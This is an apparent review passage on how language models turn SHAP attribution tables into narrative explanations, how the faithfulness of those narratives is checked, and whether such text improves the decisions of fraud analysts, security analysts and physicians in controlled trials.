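Another option is to have the model write the calculations when someone asks a question. In *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026), a language model is given the question and a preview of the tables, writes a Python program to analyse them, and bases its statistical statements on the program's output. If the program crashes, another model repairs it. Nobody has to anticipate the question, and the program does the arithmetic. But the model again chooses what to compare, which even GPT 6 had trouble with in the official-statistics test. The repair step also won't catch a program that averages the wrong months, because it will run without crashing.

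Language models can also help write the fixed code before anyone uses it. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, language models write the program that generates the sentences, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that they also help build and audit the calculations. This suits a bank that handles the same kind of alert thousands of times, because its experts can test the program once and reuse it. An epidemiologist with a one-off question has no tested program, so they need to check the generated calculation as well as the sentence.

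## Turning feature attributions into prose

A SHAP table already shows which features mattered most and which way each one pushed the score, so a language model needs no further arithmetic to turn it into an attribution narrative. But designers usually also ask for an explanation of why each feature mattered. The table contains no reasons, so the language model has to supply them from its own knowledge.

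### What the model receives

The first step is to shorten the table. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for spotting money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Each prediction comes with 280 feature attributions, and the language model receives the ten largest, positive or negative. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave the model four, and Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave it three.

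The prompt that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wrote in 2024 became a model for later studies. It explains SHAP, describes the dataset, gives the predicted probability and includes a table listing each feature's name, attribution, value in this case, average value and a short description. Its rules specify about ten sentences of continuous prose that make the order and direction of the features clear and suggest why each one could have had its effect. With a brief prompt that contained the same data but not these rules, rank accuracy fell from 82–93% to 64–80%, depending on the model.

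Units are easy to get wrong. In the card-payment example the attributions are parts of a probability, but in the money-mule system they add up to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, an attribution of +0.34 multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which would raise a probability of 10% to 13.5%, or one of 50% to 58%. The sentence "The amount added 34 percentage points" would give the right direction but the wrong size in both cases.

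The money-mule prompt also requires the model to name the features behind each red flag, so an analyst can trace a warning back to the table. Experts occasionally rate the texts on the same screen that analysts use to sort the alerts.

### Checking rank, sign and value

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also introduced the standard check. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the attributions, and lists the rank, sign and value that the text gives each feature. Ordinary code then compares this list with the table. Suppose the investigator receives this text about the card payment:

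> The amount of €1,840 raised the fraud score most, followed by the new device and a burst of payments. The account is six years old, which also made the payment look slightly riskier.

| Feature | Rank: text / table | Sign: text / table | Value: text / table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1 / 1 | + / + | €1,840 / €1,840 |
| Device | 2 / 2 | + / + | new / new |
| Rapid payments | 3 / 3 | + / + | none / three |
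| Account age | 4 / 4 | **+ / −** | six years / six years |

The text calls the account's age a risk factor, but its attribution is −0.04. Three of the four signs are right:

**Sign accuracy = matching signs ÷ signs stated = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75**

Rank accuracy is 4 ÷ 4. Value accuracy is 3 ÷ 3, because "a burst" gives no number to compare and is left out. A later version of the check counts a missing value as correct instead. If the text gave the wrong amount, value accuracy would be 0.67 under the first rule and 0.75 under the second, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

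Swapping two features produces two rank errors, which makes rank accuracy look worse than the other scores. The original formula does not penalize omissions, so all three scores would be perfect if the text left out the account's age. The check also does not measure the size of an effect, so "the account's age sharply lowered the score" would pass even if the effect were small.

To test the extraction step, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the attributions in 60 tables before a model wrote about them, so that the texts would contain errors. GPT-4o flagged all 60 texts, and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct narratives that the researchers had written. The four models they compared, all from 2024, got at least 96% of signs and 82% to 98% of ranks right. People also make mistakes at this task; the researchers' own narratives scored about 97% on signs and 94–97% on ranks.

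In the most revealing test, the researchers reversed every sign in the tables and the order of the features, so that scoring goals, for example, appeared to reduce a football team's chance of an award. A faithful text would have repeated the false signs, but 15–31% of the signs in the texts matched the original table, compared with about 4% expected from ordinary errors. In the data about school students, the models most often restored the original sign for having failed classes before.

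Kochelka and colleagues found that newer language models were almost as faithful to false facts as to true ones. The results for feature attributions may differ because a model can copy an odd date without comment but has to invent a reason for an odd sign. An odd sign may be the first indication that a predictive model has learned something wrong. If a fraud model treated new devices as evidence against fraud, the bank would need to know, but a narrative that gave the expected sign would hide the problem.

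### Returning errors to the writer

Once code can find the errors, a system can send them back for correction. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a loop in which one call to a language model writes the narrative, another extracts the ranks, signs and values, and code reports any mismatch. The model then revises the narrative until no mismatch remains or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds.

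He and Martens used 100 cases, 20 from each of five datasets on exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. DeepSeek V3 wrote the first drafts about the four most important features. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked and rewrote the drafts, it flagged 30 at the start, six after one revision and three after two. Sign accuracy rose from 0.958 to 1.000 and rank accuracy from 0.905 to 0.990. Because each draft covered four features, even the high starting scores left almost a third of the drafts with at least one error. This 30% error rate is not typical, because He and Martens chose the worst of four sets of drafts to leave room for improvement.

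The kind of feedback mattered more for some models than for others. The table shows how many of the 100 narratives each system still flagged after two revisions.

| Model | Feedback names the error | Feedback gives the correction | Correction plus style advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
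| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

Claude and GPT-5 could find the right table entry when told only that something, such as a sign, was wrong. The other three models did much better when code gave them the exact correction.

Style advice undid much of the progress. The last column gives the results after another call to the model suggested ways to make the text flow better, and rank accuracy ended below its starting point for all five models. One suggestion was to move a sentence about an applicant's other instalment plans, which counted against the applicant, so that the favourable factors came together. That would make the text smoother, but its order would no longer match the features' importance. The model also sometimes recommended reversing an effect because the opposite made more sense. Some of this damage is avoidable, because a narrative can group its points by direction and still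 state that a feature was "the third most important".

Many of the remaining errors were in the check rather than the text. He and Martens let the version that gives corrections run for up to ten rounds, then inspected the 27 narratives that the five models still flagged. In 23 of them, the error was in the extraction, usually because words such as "slightly", "minor" and "modest" left the order of the features unclear. An investigator reading such a text could not be sure of the order either. The clearest revisions stated each feature's rank ("the second most impactful factor"), which also made them easier to check.

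Having five models vote on the extraction cut Claude's flagged narratives from three to one, but it worsened the results for DeepSeek, which was better at extraction than the models that could outvote it. Longer narratives were also harder, with GPT-5's final rank accuracy falling from 0.97 with four features to 0.83 with eight.

As in DeepFaith, the same check determines when revision stops and measures the result, so a text with an error the check misses would count as a success. He and Martens did not look for missed errors, and relied on the 2024 test in which GPT-4o had caught all 60 faulty texts. Those texts were based on shuffled tables and often had several errors each, so a single reversed sign in an otherwise correct text may be easier to miss.

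### Differences between social groups

Errors in narratives can also affect some people more than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues studied 400 loan applicants, employees, school students and law school applicants for whom a predictive model had made an unfavourable prediction. Five language models explained each prediction in a text addressed to that person. The predictive models did not use protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health, and the prompt stated this.

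To find the source of any difference, the researchers generated each narrative in three ways: with the person's protected attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one of them swapped. If changing only "female" to "male" alters the text, the label caused the difference. If women's and men's narratives still differ when the label is hidden, something else in their records is the cause.

After correcting for the large number of comparisons, they found 59 significant differences: 19 in faithfulness, 34 in coverage and six in tone. The table gives one or two examples of each.

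| What differed | Model | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the top feature was right | GPT-4o mini | women / men (employees) | 37% / 70% |
| Text denied that race and gender played a role | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | non-white / white (law applicants) | 38% / 12% |
| Text mentioned health | GPT-4o mini | poor / good health (students) | 28% / 2% |
| Tone, from −1 to 1 | GPT-4.1 | boys / girls (students) | 0.37 / 0.44 |

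The faithfulness gap between women and men came from how GPT-4o mini described experience, not from the word "woman". Having one to five years' experience counted in favour of every employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated only long experience as an advantage. The mistake affected women more often because 53% of them had one to five years' experience, compared with 26% of the men.

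Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In 86% of sign errors, a feature that had helped the person appeared as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Some models invented problems when the table contained none. Their explanations described students with no failed classes as having "faced challenges in the past", and employees with outside job offers as having received few. An investigator's alert could contain similar errors, because a model given a score above the threshold may present every fact as suspicious.

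The label itself usually caused the differences in coverage and tone. When the researchers relabelled non-white law applicants as white, the share of their narratives with a denial fell from 38% to 10%. The denials were true, but they took up space in narratives limited to 250 words. Narratives with a denial mentioned 11% of the features outside the top three, compared with 24% for those without. The mentions of health were worse, because almost half of those about students in poor health presented it as affecting the result, although the prompt had ruled this out. The difference in tone is small, and it was measured by counting positive and negative words from a list developed for product reviews.

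Using a more expensive model and leaving protected attributes out of the prompt each solved part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the most expensive models tested, got 99% and 94% of signs right and showed no significant differences in faithfulness. The two smallest models got only 71% and 76% right. Leaving out protected attributes removed most of the differences in coverage and tone, but it could not fix errors caused by other features, and it increased the number of made-up values in GPT-4o mini's texts. Only the two expensive models, when prompted without protected attributes, showed no significant differences of any kind, and 100 people per dataset are too few to rule out small ones. The study did not test how applicants understood the texts.

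### NEURON's clinical narratives

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, applied the compute-first approach to a system that predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Python code writes passages listing the main features with their values and effects. A language model with 14 billion parameters then combines these passages with clinical thresholds from the literature, standard medical terms and the patient's notes.

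An LLM judge compared the narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Criterion | SHAP as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| **Average** | **0.558** | **0.807** |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues call these criteria "human-aligned", but no clinician has yet rated the texts. The narratives did better only because the judge found them more sensible and useful; faithfulness was practically equal. The faithfulness comparison is itself doubtful, because a direct rendering of the SHAP values should be almost perfectly faithful to them. Its score of 0.753 suggests that the judge was measuring something else, although small variations between SHAP runs may account for part of the shortfall.

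The system's coverage score is the share of attribution that belongs to features the narrative mentions, and it averaged 94.2%. The total excludes features with an attribution below 0.01, as well as a block of 32 numbers that encodes the patient's medical codes, because those numbers can't be put into words. The predictive model still uses them, so a narrative can omit a real influence on the prediction without lowering its coverage score. A stricter score, which requires a feature's name, value and direction all to be right, averaged 71.8%.

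Even if the 94% figure is correct, a text can still leave out something important. In the card example, the absolute values of the four attributions add up to 0.79. A text that left out the account's age would still cover 0.75 of that, or 95%.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found that the model still added information that none of its inputs contained, despite strict rules and five sources of supporting information. A smaller model they tried sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the record showed neither. All the scores come from 30 narratives generated from the same patient data, so they show how consistent the system is on one case but very little about how it would do on others.

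### When the table is at fault

The checks so far assume that the SHAP table is correct, so even a narrative that matches the table perfectly will repeat any fault in it. The most common fault arises when features are correlated. Suppose that in the bank's past data, new devices and rapid payments almost always occurred together. A model that relied only on the device would then predict fraud about as well as one that relied only on the rapid payments, and training could produce either one by chance. Together, the two features contribute 0.41 to the score. SHAP might attribute all of it to the device in one version of the model, attribute all of it to the payments in another, and split it into 0.22 and 0.19 in a third. The investigator would then read three different explanations for the same score of 0.81.

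*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed could change which feature ranked as more important. The alternative is to average over several models and report a tie when features are interchangeable. For the card payment, the new device and the rapid payments together added 0.41 in all three versions, so a narrative could include that total.

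Many SHAP methods estimate attributions from random samples, so the attributions can change even when the model does not. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the calculation on a fixed model with different random seeds, and the top-ranked feature changed in some cases. A narrative with a rank accuracy of 1.00 against one attribution table could therefore score 0.50 against another, equally valid table.

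A sound table of attributions can still be too narrow. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026), a paper on fraud scores, notes that narratives based on a single prediction may leave out patterns across the whole model and the context of the transaction. An investigator would want to know if the bank's model gives a high score to nearly every payment from a new device, but one customer's attributions can't show that.

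### Why attributions look like causes

One of the loan narratives in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues scored 100% on rank, sign and value. It ended with advice to request a much shorter loan, ideally close to 18 months instead of 48, as the most effective way to improve the chance of approval. The advice may be good, but the SHAP table does not support it, because attributions divide up the score for the current loan and do not show how a different loan would score.

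In the card payment example, too, the device's +0.22 is an average, so changing only the device could lower the score by more or less than that. Lowering the score would not change how likely the payment is to be genuine.

People mistake feature attributions for the effects of changing a feature even without a language model. *EUCA* (2021), a study of how end users understand explanations, showed participants feature attributions as bar charts. Some assumed that the attributions were causal, and one planned to "target the biggest factors" to improve their health. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants usually read the ranking correctly, but four also took the sign and size of an attribution as a guide to how to change the feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that specialists make this mistake too. It lists typical wrong statements from published research, including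 the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.

Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse attribution with causation. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives the example of a model that rates a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment as high "because" the person is 56 or older. The sentence is meant to describe how the model reached its rating, but readers will probably take it to mean that age causes unemployment. A language model that has to suggest why a feature mattered will usually make a causal claim about the world, since the table contains nothing about how the predictive model works. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) therefore lists this confusion among the risks of generating text directly from attributions.

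Some researchers want explanations to use more causal language. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) argues that a text which only reports what the model predicted is a description, that a real explanation has to identify causes and effects, and that evaluators should measure whether a text does so. Under such a measure, texts would score higher for causal claims that a SHAP table cannot support. Those claims need separate evidence, such as a medical guideline or an experiment, and the reader should be able to see which sentences rest on it.

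To answer a question about the model more directly, the bank could rerun the fraud model with a known device in place of the new one and have code report the new score. Anyone with access to the model can check the claim "With a known device, the score would have been 0.55." The claim holds only for that one change to that one payment, but four participants in the *Explanation Navigator* study drew general conclusions from single changes of this kind too.

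## Whether explanation text improves experts' decisions

An attribution narrative can match the SHAP table on every rank, sign and value and still not change what the investigator does about the €1,840 payment. To test whether the text helps, researchers have to give all readers the same record and prediction, show the text to only some of them, and compare how often the two groups decide correctly. Few experiments do this. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that administrators with Microsoft's assistant were about 35% more accurate and 30% faster than those without it. Like Microsoft's trial with security professionals, theirs compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't isolate the effect of the text.

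### Four ways to explain a security alert

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared written reasons with other ways of explaining an alert. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each judged 16 simulated alerts as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Every alert came with an AI recommendation, and each participant saw four alerts with each of these displays:

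- **Confidence bar:** a continuous scale of how likely the recommendation was to be right.
- **Written rationale:** two or three sentences from a GPT model, moving from an observation to a conclusion.
- **Counterfactual:** a statement of what would change the recommendation, for instance that the alert would get a lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats.
- **Hybrid:** a confidence bar, with a written rationale that the reader could open.

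| | Confidence bar | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed their judgment after the explanation | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |
| "Trust calibration" (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

People decided fastest with the written rationale, but they were less accurate than with the counterfactual or the hybrid. Since the hybrid also contained a written rationale, the text itself probably did not cause the lower accuracy. Someone who opens a rationale to settle a doubt may read it more critically than someone who sees it straight away. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted the rationales uncritically, but gives no separate accuracy figures for analysts and students.

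The differences are also small in absolute terms. Participants made 96 judgments with each display, so the gap between 71% and 78% is about seven correct answers, which would normally be within the range of chance. Rajhans reports the gap as statistically significant (p = 0.03), which would require participants' scores to vary much less than scores based on four alerts each usually do.

No group saw the recommendation without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the rationale helped. It also leaves open how often the recommendations were right, so we can't tell whether people did well by following good advice or by catching bad advice. The "trust calibration" score in the last row of the table doesn't settle this, because it came from a trust questionnaire on which a person who trusted every wrong recommendation would have scored highly. Rajhans, a software engineering manager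 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary because the sample was small.

### Wrong verdicts with plausible reasons

A larger trial tested what happens when an AI's verdict and its stated reason are both wrong. Bono (2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*) recruited 167 professional security analysts to test a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Each analyst judged 25 real emails as malicious or not. Fifty-two worked without AI, 56 saw the product's verdicts and could read a brief written justification for each, and 59 received the emails in the product's order of priority with no mention of AI.

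The product had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue. One malicious email carried the verdict "not malicious" and a justification taken from a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, carried the justification written for a genuine one. One harmless email carried a false "malicious" verdict. None of the false justifications obviously contradicted the email.

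| Email and the product's verdict | What the table counts | With verdicts and justifications | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, verdict right | called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, verdict right | called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, verdict wrong | called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, verdict wrong | called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Only the second and fourth rows show statistically significant differences. A "malicious" verdict hardly changed what analysts decided, but a "harmless" one made them much more willing to let an email through. About 26 of the 56 analysts with the product missed the planted attack, compared with about nine of the 52 without it. The practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues feared this kind of error most.

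The verdicts did more good than harm unless a missed attack counts as more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. In an average queue, analysts with the product raised about four fewer false alarms on the 19 emails it correctly cleared, but were about 29 percentage points more likely to miss the planted attack. The trial gave four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so under its scoring the analysts gained about four points per queue and lost just over one.

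Bono concludes that analysts don't need to review emails the product classifies as harmless, since they would mostly agree with it. But 54% of the analysts who saw the false verdict still caught the attack, and nobody would have caught it if analysts had skipped those emails.

The trial can't separate the effect of the justifications from that of the verdicts because no group saw the verdicts alone. The verdict appeared on the main screen, while the justification was in a separate file that analysts may not have opened. The justifications probably contributed little to the product's main benefit, which was that analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono, who works for Microsoft, attributes 83% of this gain to removing supposedly harmless emails from the queue and 17% to the verdicts and justifications together.

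### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Before language models were in common use, researchers at Feedzai, the company behind the fraud interface described earlier, had separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to review real payments to an online retailer. All the payments had scores in the uncertain middle range, and half were fraudulent. The explanations were lists rather than prose. Each described the six features with the largest attributions in everyday words, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The attributions came from SHAP or one of two similar methods, LIME and TreeInterpreter.

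The analysts judged 62% of payments correctly from the data alone. When they also saw the fraud score, accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. With the score and an explanation, it was 57–60%. The explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The drop from 62% to 51% was itself significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). The clearest effect was on speed. Analysts took 60 seconds per payment with the data alone and 43–50 seconds with the score and an explanation.

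*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports a second experiment with the same three analysts and the same retailer. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, and analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

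The main outcome was now the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. Approving a genuine payment earned four times its value, once for the sale and three times for the customer's future purchases. Blocking a genuine payment cost 0.8 times its value, because the retailer had a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Approving a fraudulent payment cost three times its value.

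**Revenue lost = (0.8 × value of genuine payments blocked + 3 × value of fraudulent payments approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine payments)**

With these weights, blocking the €1,840 payment would cost €1,472 if it was genuine, and approving it would cost €5,520 if it was fraudulent. Either error would count as one mistake in a measure of accuracy.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine payments blocked | Revenue lost | Time |
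|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62 s |

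LIME had the highest accuracy of the options but the lowest revenue. Analysts who saw its explanations blocked the fewest genuine payments, which raised accuracy, but they missed more fraud than with the score alone, and missing fraud cost far more than blocking genuine payments. Accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is rare. Approving every payment would have been about 85% accurate, better than any option in the table, but would have caught no fraud.

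These differences between LIME and the score alone could be due to chance. The statistically reliable findings are that SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by 14–16 seconds without improving their decisions, and that the placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

The score also had a different effect in the second experiment, where it raised accuracy by 5.6 points, than in the first, where it lowered accuracy by 11. Almost all of the improvement came from blocking fewer genuine payments. Those mistakes cost little, so lost revenue hardly changed. The choice of outcome explains part of the difference between the experiments. The share of fraud explains another part, because analysts used to mostly genuine payments will approve too many when half are fraudulent.

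The analysts felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27–36% with a real explanation. They rated the placebo explanations as poor information but made equally good decisions with them.

The longer preprint, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), includes interviews that may explain how long the analysts took. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense and got faster, while another read every explanation and checked it against the data. The analysts wanted reasons they could easily verify and information on how accurate similar explanations had been.

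Three analysts are a small sample for any conclusion, even though they were all the partner organization had. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the placebos last, and may have learned to ignore explanations by then. A language model could present the same six features in more readable text, but it could not add evidence about the payment beyond what those features contained.

### Doctors and lay people judging skin conditions

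Two medical studies tested explanations from language models on much larger groups. Both involved images and diagnoses, so the explanations give reasons for an AI system's diagnosis rather than summarize tables or alerts.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to judge whether photographed moles were melanoma, and 153 primary care physicians to name up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin conditions. Each participant judged 12 images, with and without AI, and the AI was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a model that can read images. Because the prediction was the same in every version, the design isolates the effect of the explanation.

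For lay people, the written reasons magnified the effect of both good and bad advice:

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects held for a less accurate AI, the text would help lay people on average as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. In cases where the AI was wrong, they would still do worst with the text.

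GPT-4V received the AI's prediction and had to justify it. In one case the AI had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation listed the usual warning signs, such as two halves that don't match. GPT-4V mostly described ambiguous features in a way that supported the prediction and rarely invented any, so a check for made-up content would have found little.

The physicians named the right condition first in 11.5% of cases without AI. This rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written reasons. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. That is true of the averages, but the difference of 8.1 points could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the text to 4.4 points better. Physicians'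 confidence did match their accuracy more closely with the text (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI).

The AI's wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protects against bad advice. In support, 320 medical students deferred to the AI more often on the same task. But the physicians' accuracy was already low, so it could not fall much, and a physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have scored the same.

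The experts also often did not follow good advice. The AI was right in about 80% of cases, but experts using it got about 33% of their first diagnoses right and included the right answer among their three diagnoses in about 60% of cases. Their apparent resistance to the AI's errors was probably partly a general reluctance to follow it, which is under-reliance.

Other experts have been much easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. Their accuracy started far higher than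 that of the primary care physicians, so it had further to fall. Each suggestion was only a category, so wrong advice can mislead experts even without persuasive text.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half judged each image before seeing the answer, and the other half saw it from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in both groups, for lay people and physicians alike.

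Seeing the AI's output first may have affected how people reached their decisions. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but this difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Among physicians, the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, in the group that read written reasons.

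In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu describes the deference in this group as particularly strong. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each, so 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The result justifies testing the order again in a larger trial. A fraud team could do the equivalent by having investigators note their first impression of the record before the summary appears, but this would add time to every alert.

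### Step-by-step reasons in radiology

The second medical study reached a more favourable conclusion about text. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

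Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the plain answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Neither the plain answer nor the list clearly improved accuracy over working alone.

However, the step-by-step group had better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed some of its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right this way, compared with 15 when it gave a plain answer. The one extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, regardless of how well the reasoning was explained.

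Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. When they kept only the cases in which all three forms were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with the plain answer, and the difference was not significant. They point out that the second check excludes the cases where the form of the advice mattered most.

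They also argue that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, but radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (about 30% of cases) as with the plain answer (25–31%). The reasoning did look safer than the list of five diagnoses. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63–80% of cases. A list of five may seem complete and so discourage people from thinking of a sixth.

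When GPT-4 was right, radiologists followed its advice 91–94% of the time with the step-by-step version and 81–90% with the plain version. If the text itself helped, it probably did so by persuading them to accept good advice. The model outperformed every group, so the radiologists, like the physicians in the dermatology study, would have done even better by always following it.

### Why the two medical results differ

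The "plain" answers in the radiology study averaged 63 words, and the published example includes several reasons for the diagnosis. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words. The study therefore compared short explanations with long ones, whereas the dermatology study compared an explanation with none.

The explanations were also produced differently. In dermatology, a separate model had already made the prediction, and GPT-4V could only give reasons for it. In radiology, GPT-4 produced the diagnosis and the reasoning together, so asking for reasoning could improve the diagnosis. An attribution narrative resembles the dermatology explanations because the fraud score is fixed before the language model starts writing.

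Readers' prior knowledge probably mattered too. Radiologists without AI were right on 78% of the cases where all forms of advice were equally good, so they could check each step of an explanation against what they knew. Primary care physicians who recognized about one skin condition in nine had much less knowledge to check an explanation against.

The two results may not conflict, because a small benefit from the text would fit both. The dermatology interval includes benefits of up to 4.4 points, and the radiology interval includes benefits as small as 0.3 points. Neither study is large enough to show whether there is such a benefit.

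### Planted errors in summaries of records and alerts

We found no trial that planted wrong figures or omissions in summaries of records or alerts and then had experts make decisions from those summaries. The phishing trial comes closest, but its planted error was in the verdict, and analysts could inspect the whole email.

Clinicians catch some errors when their task is to look for them. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, clinicians rated summaries and could compare them with the full record. One summary said that a patient's diabetes medication was increased because control was worsening. A clinician noticed that the record gave a different reason: the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A doctor who read only the summary might have thought the diabetes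 was getting worse.

In a survey, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI to draft documents reported checking about 70% of the drafted content on average. They may have concentrated on the riskiest passages, but an experiment that asks people to search for errors will probably overestimate how many they catch in ordinary work.

The existing studies also show why such a trial is hard to design. Researchers would have to plant omissions that matter, and experts disagree about which ones do. The two clinicians working with Lin and colleagues agreed on only half of the omissions that at least one of them considered meaningful. Judging the harm also takes time, because a clinician has to compare each summary with the full patient record, as one did for Liu and colleagues.

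Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Fox and colleagues tested an LLM judge on a measure where chance is 0.5. It scored 0.94 on false statements they had planted in notes and 0.83 on errors from a collection curated by physicians. People might show a similar gap.

For the card payment, a trial could give all investigators the same record and fraud score but divide them into four groups. The first would get no text, the second the correct summary, the third a summary with "twelve times the usual amount", and the fourth a summary without the account's age. Each group would need enough genuine and fraudulent payments to measure both kinds of mistake, which the researchers would weight by cost. They would also log whether investigators opened the record. If the fourth group blocked more genuine payments than the second, the omission would be the cause, and the researchers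 could use the log to see whether checking the record had prevented some of the harm.

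## How fluent text changes confidence and perceived trust

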